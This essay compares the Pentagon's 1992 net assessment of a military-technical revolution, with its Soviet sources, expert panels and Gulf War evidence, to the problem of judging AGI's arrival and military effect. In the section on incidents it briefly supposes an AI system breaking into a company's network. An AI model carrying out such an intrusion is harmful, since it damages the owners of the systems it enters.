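# The Pentagon's 1992 assessment of a military-technical revolution as a test case for assessing AGI

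## What the 1992 assessment was and why it is compared with AGI

In July 1992 the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), a small office in the US Department of Defense, sent the Secretary of Defense a study titled *The Military-Technical Revolution*. Andrew Krepinevich, the Army lieutenant colonel who wrote it, concluded that precision weapons, sensors and computer networks had probably begun to change warfare. Andrew Marshall, the office's director, told the Secretary that the change could be as large as the one tanks and aircraft had brought about. The American debate of the 1990s over a "revolution in military affairs" started largely from this study.

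Governments now face similar questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system as able as people at most cognitive tasks. They have to judge whether a change of that scale is under way, how far it has got, and what institutions should do before the answer is obvious. The Pentagon tried to answer such questions in 1992 without a settled method, and three decades of later events make it possible to check its answers. But it is only one case, and it concerned weapons that the American military was itself paying for.

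### The office and its director

ONA began in 1973, after an agreement between Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger. Its job was to give the Secretary of Defense an independent view of the military competition with the Soviet Union. A net assessment is a long-range comparison of how rivals stand and where trends are taking them. It is "net" because the analyst sets each side's strengths and weaknesses against the other's. It identifies problems and opportunities but leaves the choice of policy to others. Marshall first hired Krepinevich to work on a typical example, a comparison of NATO and Warsaw Pact forces in Europe.

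Marshall ran the office from its founding until he retired in 2015. According to *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), a defense of the office by the Washington think tank CNAS, ONA had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million. It sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that the departments below them could not block or soften them. Marshall described its role by saying, "We're here to inform, not to please." The office worked this way until the Secretary of Defense ordered its closure in March 2025.

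### How the document came about

Marshall had been thinking about the subject for well over a decade. In the 1970s his staff noticed that Soviet military writers believed a period of major change in warfare had begun. In the mid-1980s he co-chaired a working group for a government commission on long-term strategy, which looked twenty years ahead and named major change in warfare as one of three developments that planners should watch. By 1987 he had concluded that the Soviet writers were right, according to *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs* (2011) by Barry Watts, who had served twice in ONA and was well placed to know. Marshall had therefore largely made up his mind when he commissioned the 1992 assessment, which affects how much its main finding proves.

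The dates come from Krepinevich (2002), *The Military-Technical Revolution*, the edition that made the 1992 text public. On December 19, 1990, while American forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf for the war against Iraq, Marshall held a meeting on how to study the security environment after that war. He said he wanted to move beyond the Cold War balance assessments, although the Soviet Union still existed. Two days later he asked Krepinevich to start thinking about how military competition might change, and who the competitor would be if Soviet power kept declining.

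They met again on January 24, 1991, early in the air campaign against Iraq. They discussed how they would recognize a new blitzkrieg and whether they could estimate the size of the change as well as its form. Marshall observed that such changes had typically surprised armed forces. On August 1, 1991, he told a small group of advisers that he intended to undertake a different kind of net assessment, though he was not sure it could be done. The advisers thought the matter too important to ignore, and the job went to Krepinevich.

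The participants do not quite agree on when the work began. Watts puts Marshall's request in late January 1991, Marshall remembered "late 1990 or perhaps early 1991", and Krepinevich treats the August meeting as the formal start. The text, a little over fifty pages long, took about eleven months counting from August or eighteen counting from January, which nobody in 1992 had reason to think slow.

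ONA circulated the text in July 1992, and most readers liked it. This somewhat surprised Krepinevich and Marshall, because the text strongly implied that the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps would have to reform fundamentally. Krepinevich finished a second, fuller version in July 1993.

That same month Marshall began to replace the name "military-technical revolution" (MTR) with "revolution in military affairs" (RMA). Both were Soviet terms. He made the change because some readers took MTR to mean a revolution in technology and little else, while he thought new equipment would achieve little until forces had worked out new ways of fighting and, often, new organizations. Watts adds that Marshall expected technology to be the least important element of the mature revolution. In a memo of August 1993, Marshall wrote that the most important task for the next few years was to search more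 actively for insight into changes in doctrine, concepts and organization. Lawrence (2025), a military historian, reposted the memo in *Some Thoughts on Military Revolutions* but did not endorse it, because he has always believed in an *evolution* in military affairs. The new name caught on, and by April 1994, when the US Army War College held its strategy conference with ONA's help, the college's Strategic Studies Institute was already treating MTR as the older and narrower term.

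The text took longer to reach the public. The National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified records, filed a freedom-of-information request for the assessment in November 1995 and in February 1997 received a copy with passages removed. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, the think tank that Krepinevich directed by then, published the assessment in 2002.

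In his foreword to that edition, Marshall called the assessment untypical of his office. It had very little to do with classified information, because it speculated about the future. ONA also brought in many panels of experts, where it would normally have relied on a small group or one person, in the hope that people across the defense world would come to share a vocabulary for discussing the change. The 1992 document was still classified, and Marshall ruled in 1997 that parts of it had to stay secret. But most of the argument rested on history, published Soviet theory and informed guesswork. People outside government could have written much of it, and the same is presumably true of a first assessment of AGI.

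### What counts as a military-technical revolution

Krepinevich's definition has four parts, and all four have to come together:

- **Technological change**, such as better engines or radio.
- **Military systems** that put the technology to use, such as the tank.
- **Operational innovation**, meaning a worked-out idea of how forces will fight with the new equipment.
- **Organizational adaptation**, such as a new type of division built around that idea.

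The combination must fundamentally change how armed forces conduct operations and make them dramatically more effective. Krepinevich thought the revolution he saw coming might make forces ten or more times as effective as those of the previous ten to twenty years. The definition does not require the change to be fast. He estimated that the move from the trenches of the First World War to the mobile warfare of the Second took a generation, and that nuclear weapons and the doctrine for them took ten to fifteen years.

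The fall of France in 1940 shows why Krepinevich wanted all four parts. Both the French and German armies had tanks, aircraft and radios. But the Germans had also worked out blitzkrieg, in which fast armored columns with air support break through a front and keep going, and had built Panzer divisions to carry it out. Krepinevich attributed the difference to Germany's greater skill at operational and organizational innovation on land. He thought that leaders who missed such revolutions had often noticed the new technology but failed to find the concepts and organizations that would exploit it. Skill in one kind of warfare also does not necessarily carry over to another. In the air, Germany failed to exploit the new technologies fully and suffered for it in the Battle of Britain.

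Nuclear weapons fit this pattern less well. Krepinevich wrote that the technology was so radical that it convinced nearly all observers that warfare had changed. An office like ONA is most useful in cases like the 1920s, when the machines existed but people still disagreed about how to use them, and has little to add when everyone can already see the change. Which of these cases AGI will resemble is an open question, and the answer affects how much such an office could contribute.

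Watts cites one critic of the definition, the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who holds that none of the proposed definitions identifies any revolutionary period in the conduct of conventional war since 1918, which excludes even blitzkrieg. The definition's boundaries are also loose. In 1992 Krepinevich counted about four earlier revolutions in two centuries, and two years later, in *Cavalry to Computer*, published in The National Interest, he counted as many as ten since the fourteenth century. Hearing that another revolution has begun is less informative when past ones are so easy to find.

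### The four questions

In the memorandum that went to the Secretary with the Office of Net Assessment study, Marshall listed the questions behind it:

1. Is a military-technical revolution under way?
2. If so, is it at its beginning, middle or end?
3. What is its nature: which technologies are causing it, and what changes in warfare should one expect?
4. Who else is likely to take part over the next twenty years?

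He then raised four management problems for the Secretary to consider: how to identify the right innovations, how to encourage people to pursue them, how to change the way the Pentagon bought equipment, and what part allies would play. His answers to the main questions were tentative but fairly optimistic. He thought a revolution was in its early stages and the United States was ahead in most of the relevant skills. The most capable potential competitors were allies with no strong reason to compete, and Russia could probably not compete effectively for a decade or more. "We have time", he concluded, to think through how to proceed.

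### What AGI means

The 1992 assessment began by defining its subject, which would be harder to do for AGI. In *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gives the common definition of AGI as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. One of the earliest definitions, in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, included military use. Gubrud described AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations".

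Later definitions mostly come from the companies. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging", about as capable as an unskilled person, to "Superhuman", and placed the chatbots of the time at the lowest level. Others have proposed economic tests, such as $100 billion in profits or world economic growth of 10% a year. METR uses a demanding definition, AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including complex projects that last months.

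An assessor's choice among these definitions partly determines the answer. A company might earn $100 billion from a system that could not finish a months-long project on its own, and a system that could finish one might take years to show up in growth figures. The definitions based on ability also leave out what people do with the machine, which Krepinevich considered half of the matter.

### Speed and private origin

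Two differences between the cases could make the 1992 procedure useless for AGI, and the first is speed. Krepinevich thought the change he described could run for another one or two decades, so ONA had time for a preliminary study, a fuller one a year later and a period of experiment after that. Expected timelines for AGI are shorter and much less settled. METR reports that some researchers expect a few more years of scaling (training models with more computing power and data) to be enough, while others think fundamentally new approaches are necessary. It also notes that AI systems short of AGI might automate a substantial part of AI research, which would speed up the rest. If that happens, an assessment that takes a year could be out of date by the time it reaches the minister.

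The other difference is where the technology comes from. The American military had started the technical changes that worried the Soviet writers, and ONA sat inside the department that ran the programs. By contrast, *SCSP's Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, says that private companies alone develop the most capable models and that the Pentagon is "a distant observer" of the race toward AGI. The memo also suggests that by the end of the decade the US military could conceivably be the fourth most powerful entity in the country, behind three AI developers. That suggestion is more lobbying rhetoric than forecast, but the point about who builds the models does not depend on it.

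The two differences may also have opposing effects. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare* doubts that AGI will arrive at one identifiable moment, and argues from the history of military innovation that a technical breakthrough is not the same as adoption by a government. American companies could then lead the world while the American government lagged behind. If that is right, assessors would need to track both fast development in the companies and slower adoption in the armed forces, and the 1992 procedure might still suit tracking adoption.

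### Who has drawn the comparison

Many people have compared today's AI with the RMA. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* argues that AI and autonomous systems are bringing about such a revolution now. In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) invoke Marshall's mid-1990s argument about information superiority and urge armed forces to compete over how well they turn data into working models instead of racing to deploy AI for its own sake. The closest thing to a new preliminary assessment may be a RAND study, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which breaks war down into contests such as hiding versus finding and asks how AI might shift the balance in each. *Engines of Power* (2021) instead compares AI to electricity, a general-purpose technology.

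The literature on AGI itself is thin, and hardly anyone seems to have applied the 1992 assessment's method to it. Strategists more often compare AGI to nuclear weapons. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned with RAND, includes papers on how the AGI race relates to the nuclear revolution. A dissenting piece from the same institute, *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that AGI would be an information technology, and that past efforts to control other information technologies are a better guide. That would make AGI closer to what ONA was studying in 1992.

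Rong and Hu (2025), two Chinese officers, dispute the view that AI merely improves existing weapons and cannot bring about a true military revolution. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, an article for the Chinese military's official newspaper, they argue that AGI is different, chiefly because it would speed up science and technology in general. They expect it to disrupt the concept of war far more than "mechanization" or "informatization" did. Hu has relevant experience, having designed the Chinese military's first large-scale computer wargaming system. But the article is a newspaper essay and doesn't estimate how far along the change is, and its translator found no visible follow-up to it in Chinese military writing.

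Hopkins (2022), in *Singularity Race*, a thesis at the US Army's staff college, treats superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, as a candidate for the next military revolution. He starts from a historians' list of five such revolutions, from the creation of the modern state to nuclear weapons, and builds toward a fictional scenario in which an adversary uses a superintelligent system. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, expects AGI within a decade and argues that conventional strategic and military frameworks cannot contain or manage it, so he would reject this whole approach. He may be right about managing it, but an office that has to brief a minister next month would still need to say whether the change has started and who is taking part.

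## Deciding whether a revolution is under way

ONA tentatively answered yes to Marshall's first question. It relied on Soviet military theory, an analogy with the years between the world wars, agreement among panels of experts, and the 1991 war against Iraq. The Soviet theory was probably the best evidence, because it came first and the Soviet theorists would have preferred to be wrong. The evidence from the panels and the war overlapped so heavily that together it should count for little more than one piece of evidence.

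### Assault Breaker and its Soviet readers

In 1978 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a program called Assault Breaker. NATO worried that if a Soviet attack on Western Europe opened a gap in its lines, fresh armored divisions would move up from the rear and pour through it. Only manned aircraft could reach those divisions on the way, and they had to fly over enemy territory. Assault Breaker was meant to attack the columns with missiles from a safer distance. Pentagon officials believed it could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to stop the reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough.

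Soviet officers took such programs very seriously. Krepinevich attributes this partly to their anxiety at watching a more advanced rival turn new technology into weapons. They began to speculate about how American forces might organize to use it. Marshall recalled that the Soviets were working out the long-term consequences while the Americans were not. Watts quotes Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, as saying in the newspaper *Red Star* in May 1984 that the new nonnuclear weapons would raise the destructive potential of conventional arms "by at least an order of magnitude" and bring them closer to weapons of mass destruction. Krepinevich's tenfold estimate matches this figure, so ONA may have inherited it from the Soviets.

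In *Another View of the Revolution in Military Affairs*, the defense analyst Jeffrey Cooper (1994) traces Ogarkov's theory to the problem of winning decisively in a European theater full of armored divisions, where both sides were backed by nuclear forces. By the early 1980s Ogarkov feared that the Americans might have solved it first.

### From sensor to strike

The Soviets called the new combination a reconnaissance-strike complex. In the version that Assault Breaker suggested to them, it would work roughly as follows:

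1. An airborne radar looks deep into enemy territory. The American Pave Mover radar could both map the ground and pick out moving vehicles.
2. An automated command post combines the radar's reports with those of other sensors, chooses targets and assigns weapons to them.
3. A missile flies to the area and releases a load of smaller munitions.
4. Each munition finds a vehicle with its own sensor and steers into it.
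5. The sensors look again to check the damage, and the command post orders another strike if necessary.

Most of the gain comes from how quickly and reliably these steps follow one another. A tank column moves, so an accurate missile is useless if the report of the column's position is too old. The Soviets expected such a complex to shorten warning times and erase the difference between the front and the rear. They also thought a defender who waited for the first blow would be increasingly likely to lose, which made striking first more tempting. They used a separate term, reconnaissance-fire complex, for short-range weapons such as artillery, according to *The Likely Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a paper the Pentagon later released.

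The Soviet theory is good evidence of a revolution. The Soviet theorists were professionals who had strong reasons to study American programs closely, and they gained nothing from the sale of American weapons. They also reached their conclusion before anyone had used the whole complex in a war, so the Gulf War could serve as a rough test of the theory. Krepinevich thought American forces might have been the first to use the complex, in that war.

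But the Soviets were mostly reacting to weapons that had not yet been fielded. One munition that grew out of Assault Breaker, the Brilliant Anti-Tank, entered development in 1984 and was to be carried by an Army missile whose program ended in 2003. ONA also influenced the Soviet views it was using as evidence. Marshall writes in his foreword to Krepinevich's text that, because the Soviets seemed so worried, his office thought it useful to intensify their concern by investing further in such systems. This was reasonable strategy, but once the United States was spending money partly to alarm the Soviets, their alarm became weaker evidence about the future of war. An assessor should therefore give the earlier Soviet writings more weight than the later ones.

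### The analogy with 1917–1939

Marshall chose the years between the world wars as a comparison for two reasons. Those years showed the scale of change that ONA expected, and the American armed forces still had much the same institutions, so their best innovations from that time might offer lessons. Neither reason shows that a revolution was under way in 1992. The analogy was useful only for suggesting what a revolution would look like, including that it would eventually produce an event like the fall of France or the carrier battle of the Coral Sea. Krepinevich conceded that nothing like this had happened yet. He compared the Gulf War to Cambrai, a First World War battle that offered only a glimpse of what tanks would do.

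The method has a selection problem because Krepinevich studied only revolutions that had happened. He found that sometimes all sides are slow to see the potential of new weapons, as in the American Civil War. Sometimes one side sees it first, as Germany did with blitzkrieg, or several see it together, as the American and Japanese navies did with carriers. And sometimes a weapon is so obviously powerful that everyone races for it. Almost any promising technology fits one of these four patterns. A fairer test would also have covered technologies that looked as promising and then disappointed. Rong and Hu mention a candidate, cyberweapons, for which many countries had high hopes that now look somewhat exaggerated.

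### How independent the panels were

ONA used its panels to find out whether other experts shared its view. Krepinevich chaired meetings of specialists from the Defense Department and the wider field of security studies, and Marshall convened other meetings. The one-page summary for the Secretary reported a "strong consensus" that a revolution was under way. Marshall was more careful in the longer memo he attached to Krepinevich's text. He called the degree of consensus surprising and added that Desert Storm, the war against Iraq, had played a major role in creating it.

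That admission greatly weakens the agreement as evidence. Suppose each expert is twice as likely to report a revolution when there is one as when there isn't. If ten experts reach that view from separate evidence, their agreement multiplies the odds of a revolution by 2 to the tenth power, or about a thousand. If all ten are reacting to the same war, their agreement may do little more than double the odds. The panels were presumably somewhere in between, but a Secretary who read only the summary could not have known this.

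The pattern of agreement also suggests a common source. According to the memo, the groups had thought hardest about a large war on land and in the air, the kind everyone had just watched, and far less about war at sea and in space, landing forces against opposition, and long-range strategic strikes. Information warfare, which Marshall thought might become the dominant area, had received little attention until very recently. Decades of NATO planning could also explain some of this emphasis. Marshall suspected that more thinking was going on than had come up in the groups, because he had only recently learned that the Navy had created a command to work on doctrine.

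Probably few American experts were unaffected by the Gulf War. Collins (1992), in *Desert Storm and the Lessons of Learning*, expected it to rank with "1914", "Munich" and "Vietnam" as a source of lessons for policymakers. Some people also had a stake in which lessons were drawn. The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War* describes military leaders who cherished their restored prestige and promoted the victory as a preview of future war.

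The design of the panels made the problem worse. Marshall wanted them to produce a shared vocabulary, which was a good way to start a debate. But once the experts had learned to talk alike, their agreement was weak evidence that they would have reached the same view independently. ONA could have asked each expert separately, before any meeting, what he had believed in July 1990 and what had since changed his mind.

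### The dispute over the Gulf War

The war's result was extraordinary. A Coalition force of 795,000 destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost about 240 people, fewer than one in 3,000. That was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its one-sided victory of 1967. Even the best published forecast of Coalition losses was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by a factor of more than ten.

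These figures come from Biddle (1996), *Victory Misunderstood*, which argues that people were wrong to conclude from them that superior technology had won the war, whether from the air or on the ground. According to Biddle, about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and at least 600 of them, more than the whole German army had in Normandy in July 1944, belonged to divisions that fought back. The newest ground equipment also seemed unnecessary, since the Marines attacked mostly in 1960s tanks without the Army's thermal sights or modern armor, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did.

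He does not think Iraqi incompetence alone explains the result either, since earlier armies had fought about as badly but inflicted heavier losses on their enemies. In his account, the interaction between skill and technology was new. At the battle of 73 Easting, three American cavalry troops overran a Republican Guard brigade and lost one vehicle to Iraqi fire. The sand the Iraqis had piled around their tanks made their positions visible from thousands of meters away and barely slowed American shells. Their forward posts gave no warning of the attack. After weeks of bombing, many crews had probably left their tanks for air-raid shelters, and some seem to have mistaken the first explosions for another air strike. Air power had thus made a mistake in ground warfare much more damaging. The same American weapons would have had far fewer openings against an alert, properly dug-in defender.

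Biddle tested this by rerunning the battle in a computer simulation. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), he reports that American losses rose more than twentyfold when the simulated Iraqis defended with high skill and both sides kept their 1991 equipment. When the Iraqis kept making mistakes but the Americans had less advanced technology, losses rose about tenfold. The original losses were very small, so the increases in vehicles lost were less dramatic than these multiples suggest. But he also cites hundreds of exercises at the Army's training center in the California desert, where a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet-type tanks regularly beat American units with the best equipment.

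The same paper answers three sets of critics:

- **Daryl Press** held that technology and skill were each enough to win alone. He cited Burqan, where Marines with older equipment beat off an Iraqi attack, and Wadi Al Batin, where the armor of American tanks protected them even at close range. Biddle objects that the Marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. At Wadi Al Batin at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored perhaps four to eleven hits, and the Iraqis still knocked out four of the supposedly near-invulnerable American tanks.
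- **Thomas Keaney** gave most of the credit to air power, as Biddle reads him.
- **Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts** credited better awareness of the situation on the battlefield, and complained that Biddle had generalized from a simulation of one short battle. He answers that the simulation takes up eight of the article's forty pages.

Biddle's argument is stronger than Press's, mainly because Press set out to explain why the victory was lopsided, when the puzzle was why the winning side's losses were unprecedentedly low. But the criticism that Biddle relies on one battle is stronger than he acknowledges, because much of his detailed evidence about Iraqi mistakes comes from 73 Easting, even apart from the simulation.

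Biddle presents his account as a challenge to the idea of a revolution, but it only partly succeeds. He still considers new technology necessary, and weapons that make mistakes far more damaging than before would change warfare a great deal if most armies make mistakes. His account does mean that we can't infer that what worked against Iraq will work against a competent enemy. Krepinevich had seen part of this in 1992. He noted that the Americans had needed nearly six months to integrate their systems, and that the Iraqis had neglected many unsophisticated steps that could have hindered the Americans.

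### Cooper's alternative

In September 1992, two months after ONA sent out its study, Cooper privately circulated a paper called *The Military Technical Revolution: Another View*. The public version of 1994 is a substantial revision, so some of its arguments may be later than 1992. Cooper accepts that there was a revolution but doubts that the Gulf War was a good guide to it, and calls lessons from such a war potentially "dangerously idiosyncratic". The United States had been able to build up its forces undisturbed, the enemy had largely Soviet equipment and training, and Washington no longer had to fear that a rival superpower would intervene.

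He also raised the possibility that the war marked the late stage of a revolution that had begun almost twenty years earlier. On this reading, the Americans had perfected an answer to Ogarkov's problem just as the problem disappeared. The same victory could therefore support either the view that the revolution had just begun or the view that it was nearly over.

Cooper's description of the experts undermines the claim of consensus even more. They largely agreed that a revolution existed, but some thought it was about to start, some that it was in progress and some that it was about to end. They had no shared definition of it, and Cooper suspected they were discussing several different revolutions. An assessor who finds that experts agree should check whether they mean the same thing.

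Cooper suggested measuring what forces could do that they couldn't do before, rather than counting sensors and missiles. An assessor would then have to distinguish a revolution from ordinary clever innovation and from forces carrying out their plans well. Cooper identified three sources of revolutions: new military technology, a new way of fighting meant to solve a strategic problem, and economic or social change that begins outside the armed forces. He thought the last kind, of which Napoleon's mass armies are the classic example, might be the hardest to recognize. A revolution caused by AGI would probably be partly of this kind, so an office that watched only weapons programs could miss it.

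### Who plays these parts for AGI

The frontier labs, which build the most capable general AI models, are now in DARPA's position. Much of the thinking about what AGI would mean also comes from these labs, so nobody quite fills Ogarkov's role of assessing the technology from outside.

This matters because in the 1970s the builders and the theorists were on opposite sides. The Soviet officers had no stake in the success of Assault Breaker, and they feared it, so they studied how an enemy would use it. When a lab both builds AI and theorizes about its effects, its forecasts also help it raise money, attract staff and influence regulators. Even warnings of danger can serve these purposes, since they imply that the product is powerful. The lab also controls much of the evidence and can choose which results to publish. On the other hand, it knows its own systems far better than the Soviets knew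 Assault Breaker, and outsiders have biases too. The builders' testimony is worth hearing, but anyone assessing AGI lacks the kind of independent reading that ONA got from the Soviet theorists.

Some claims about the revolution in the 1990s also came from interested parties. *Signs of a Revolution* (1995) concluded that most of the future advantage would come from systems operating in air and space. It was an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, which is published by an association that promotes air and space power. ONA could compare such claims with what the Soviets had written. To get a similar comparison, an AGI assessor will have to pay people with no stake in the labs, and preferably some reason to doubt them, to work out the implications of AGI.

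Statements by builders also differ in value. The English translator of Rong and Hu quotes the founder of the Chinese lab DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI", which is evidence of ambition, not progress. The head of Alibaba's Qwen team acknowledged that American labs have ten to a hundred times more computing power. His admission deserves more weight because it makes his own side look weaker, although it could also be a request for more computers. What labs build and buy is usually better evidence than what they announce, and the Soviets were likewise reacting to an actual American program.

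Capability tests, such as METR's measurements, are the AI equivalent of weapons tests on a proving ground. In Biddle's account of the Gulf War, weapons performed as well in battle as on the proving ground because the enemy's mistakes allowed it. A model's test score likewise shows what it can do under test conditions. Whether an organization gets the same performance depends on its own skill and, in a conflict, on its opponent's. Assessors could borrow Biddle's design and vary one thing at a time, testing the same model with skilled and unskilled users and against competent and careless defenders.

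AI incidents are the nearest equivalent to Desert Storm. If an AI system breaks into a company's network, everyone will have seen the same vivid event, and a panel that meets a month later will probably agree about its importance. The assessor should therefore record the members' opinions beforehand. The assessor should also ask how good the defenses were, because a break-in at a poorly defended site is weak evidence about what would happen at a well-run one.

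Rong and Hu's article in *PLA Daily* is probably the closest thing to the Soviet writings. It goes beyond general statements in a few places. Rong and Hu expect AGI-enabled weapons to favor the attacker so strongly that the best defense is to strike first, much as the Soviets had argued about precision weapons. They also think AGI would spread more easily than nuclear, biological or chemical technology, and that countries trying to catch up may well send immature systems into battle.

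Rong and Hu's single newspaper page is still much weaker evidence than Ogarkov's work was. Soviet theory developed over more than a decade and dealt with specific American programs. Rong and Hu's sources include the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a wargame study they credit to Cornell University. An American office that cited them as independent confirmation would be relying partly on Western opinions that the two had repeated.

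Translation can make this worse, because the usual Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, an ordinary aim of industrial policy. The translator argues that one recent claim that AGI is central to Beijing's strategy was made without adequately addressing this ambiguity. Rong and Hu avoid it by using the English abbreviation. The prevailing view among Western experts is that the Chinese government is not prioritizing AGI, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who supports that view, acknowledged that he could not see into China's defense sector. An AGI assessor may have only fragments to read instead of a large published literature like the one ONA had.

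### Signs of a false detection

People who already believe in a revolution can easily interpret almost anything as support for it. Krepinevich noticed that little had been written about how to fight with the new systems, and he took this as support for the view that the revolution was in an early phase. It was equally consistent with there being no revolution. Assessors can avoid this problem by setting a date in advance, after which a continued lack of new concepts counts against the finding that a revolution is under way. For AGI, the equivalent of that lack would be organizations continuing to buy better models without changing how they work.

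A forecast that moves further into the future is another warning sign. Krepinevich had allowed another one or two decades, but Marshall told the Senate in 1995 that his office was investigating the "hypothesis" of a revolution over the next twenty to fifty years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The two may not have been estimating the same thing, but a claim with fifty years to run is almost impossible to refute while it still matters. How fast AI is moving is a separate measurement, but it also requires predictions with dates, and assessors should keep the old predictions.

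Rivals should also react to a real revolution, by copying it or finding ways around it. In 2011 CSBA, the think tank that had published the 1992 text, reported Watts's finding that the United States was still the only power able to wage this kind of war, contrary to what most observers had expected in the 1990s. Rivals may lack the money to copy it or may be working on countermeasures instead, so this finding does not settle the question. But if well-informed rivals with enough money neither copied it nor worked on countermeasures, the assessor would have to consider that they had seen the same evidence and found it unconvincing.

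For AGI, the most telling evidence against a revolution may be that gains shrink as testing moves away from the model's builders. Suppose a model does well on its lab's own evaluation, does less well on tasks written by outsiders, and hardly helps ordinary staff with their own work. The lab would have improved its product, but the assessor should withdraw the claim that a revolution is under way, at least until the outside results match the lab's.

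## Estimating how far along the change is and how fast it moves

Once assessors conclude that a change is under way, they have to estimate how much time is left, because that determines whether anyone needs to act this year. Krepinevich and Marshall judged by analogy that the United States in 1992 was roughly where it had been in the early 1920s. They expected the change as a whole too soon, but this did little damage because they advised waiting. With AGI, expecting the change too soon or too late could do much more damage.

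### "The early 1920s"

Krepinevich gave different starting dates for different parts of the revolution. He suggested that the technology began with the transistor in the 1950s. The military systems followed in the 1960s and early 1970s, with reliable missiles, military satellites and the first precision weapons. The new way of operating arrived in 1991, but only in part. The technology was therefore about forty years old when the assessment described the revolution as early.

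He had two main precedents for estimating how long the rest would take. Mechanized warfare had taken a generation, and nuclear weapons had taken ten to fifteen years. Two precedents are not much to base a forecast on, and he only tentatively estimated that the change would take another one or two decades, ending between 2002 and 2012. Elsewhere he wrote that the whole transition from Cold War methods might take several decades.

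He also saw reasons why the pace might differ this time. Technology was advancing faster than in earlier revolutions, so biotechnology, robotics or directed-energy weapons such as lasers might overtake this revolution before it was complete. But he expected the pace to depend partly on how hard states competed, and the Cold War rivalry that had driven innovation was gone. His timetable was for a world without a serious competitor. Frontier labs compete intensely, so the 1992 timetable is a poor guide to AGI even if the analogy holds in other ways.

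In the memo accompanying Krepinevich's text, Marshall applied the 1920s analogy to the country's situation as well as its weapons. As in the early 1920s, the United States had no major enemy, expected low defense budgets and could not tell how or when the change would develop. The lack of an enemy was a good reason for patience, however far the technology had advanced.

He therefore advised the Pentagon to give priority for the next couple of years to shrinking the forces without demoralizing them and to carrying out its new regional strategy. Innovation and experiments with new operational concepts could become the focus two or three years later, if budgets had stabilized and the reductions were complete. He asked the Secretary for a meeting but did not propose any major change of policy in the meantime.

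Krepinevich likewise saw no need to scrap existing weapons immediately. They still compared well with those of likely enemies, and a partly modernized force could use the new methods, just as Germany had not needed to turn every division into a Panzer division. He also argued that equipment bought now might soon need replacing because technology was changing so quickly. This last argument applies well to AI, where fast change can be a reason to delay purchases as well as to assess often. An agency that builds its procedures around one model may have to rebuild them within a year.

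### Guided weapons in four wars

One way to check the 1992 estimate is to count how many of the bombs and missiles in American air campaigns were guided. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (Watts 2006) gives the numbers of guided weapons below, and *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts 2013) gives the lengths of the campaigns. The shares for 1999 and 2001–02 are commonly quoted, rounded figures.

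| Campaign | Days | Guided weapons used | Guided share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | 43 | 17,162 | under 8% |
| Serbia and Kosovo, 1999 | 78 | 6,708 | about 30% |
| Afghanistan, 2001–02 | 176 | 12,001 | just under 60% |
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 | 17,799 | about 65% |

By this measure the change was quick. American air forces went from mostly unguided to mostly guided weapons in about ten years, which is at the short end of Krepinevich's range.

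But they used barely more guided weapons in 2003 than in 1991. The share rose from 8% to 65% mainly because the number of unguided weapons fell from over 210,000 to under 10,000. Because the 2003 campaign was shorter, the daily use of guided weapons did rise, from about 400 to about 590, but this is a much smaller increase than the change in share suggests. The fall in unguided weapons is still evidence of a real change, because accurate weapons let an air force drop far fewer bombs. A Pentagon advisory panel estimated after the 1991 war that one ton of guided weapons typically replaced 12 to 20 tons of unguided ones per target destroyed. By that measure, air forces had already passed Krepinevich's tenfold threshold in the war he treated as the beginning.

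The figures also vary by source. Paul Kaminski, then the Pentagon's top weapons official, said in 1996 that only 2% of the weapons in the 1991 air war had been guided, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Air Force Magazine (2000) put the share at 9%. It also reported that laser-guided bombs made up 4.3% of the munitions but did 75% of the damage, so an assessor could have called the change barely begun or mostly complete, depending on whether they counted bombs or damage. For 2003, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 68% of 29,199 munitions were guided, a share slightly above Watts's figure.

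Kaminski also said that over 90% of the weapons American forces used in Bosnia in 1995 had been guided. In the much larger campaign over Kosovo four years later, the share fell to about 30%, so anyone who had relied on the Bosnia figure would have wrongly concluded that the transition was finished. An assessor of AI could make the same mistake by generalizing from a pilot project with a hand-picked team.

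### Marshall's slow clock

Marshall kept using interwar dates to describe how far along the change was. In 1993 he placed the American military "perhaps in 1922". Asked again in 2008, he said it was still "not at 1930". His estimate had moved forward by less than eight years in fifteen. If it had advanced at the same rate as the real calendar, 2008 would have corresponded to 1937, and an event like the fall of France would have been due around 2011.

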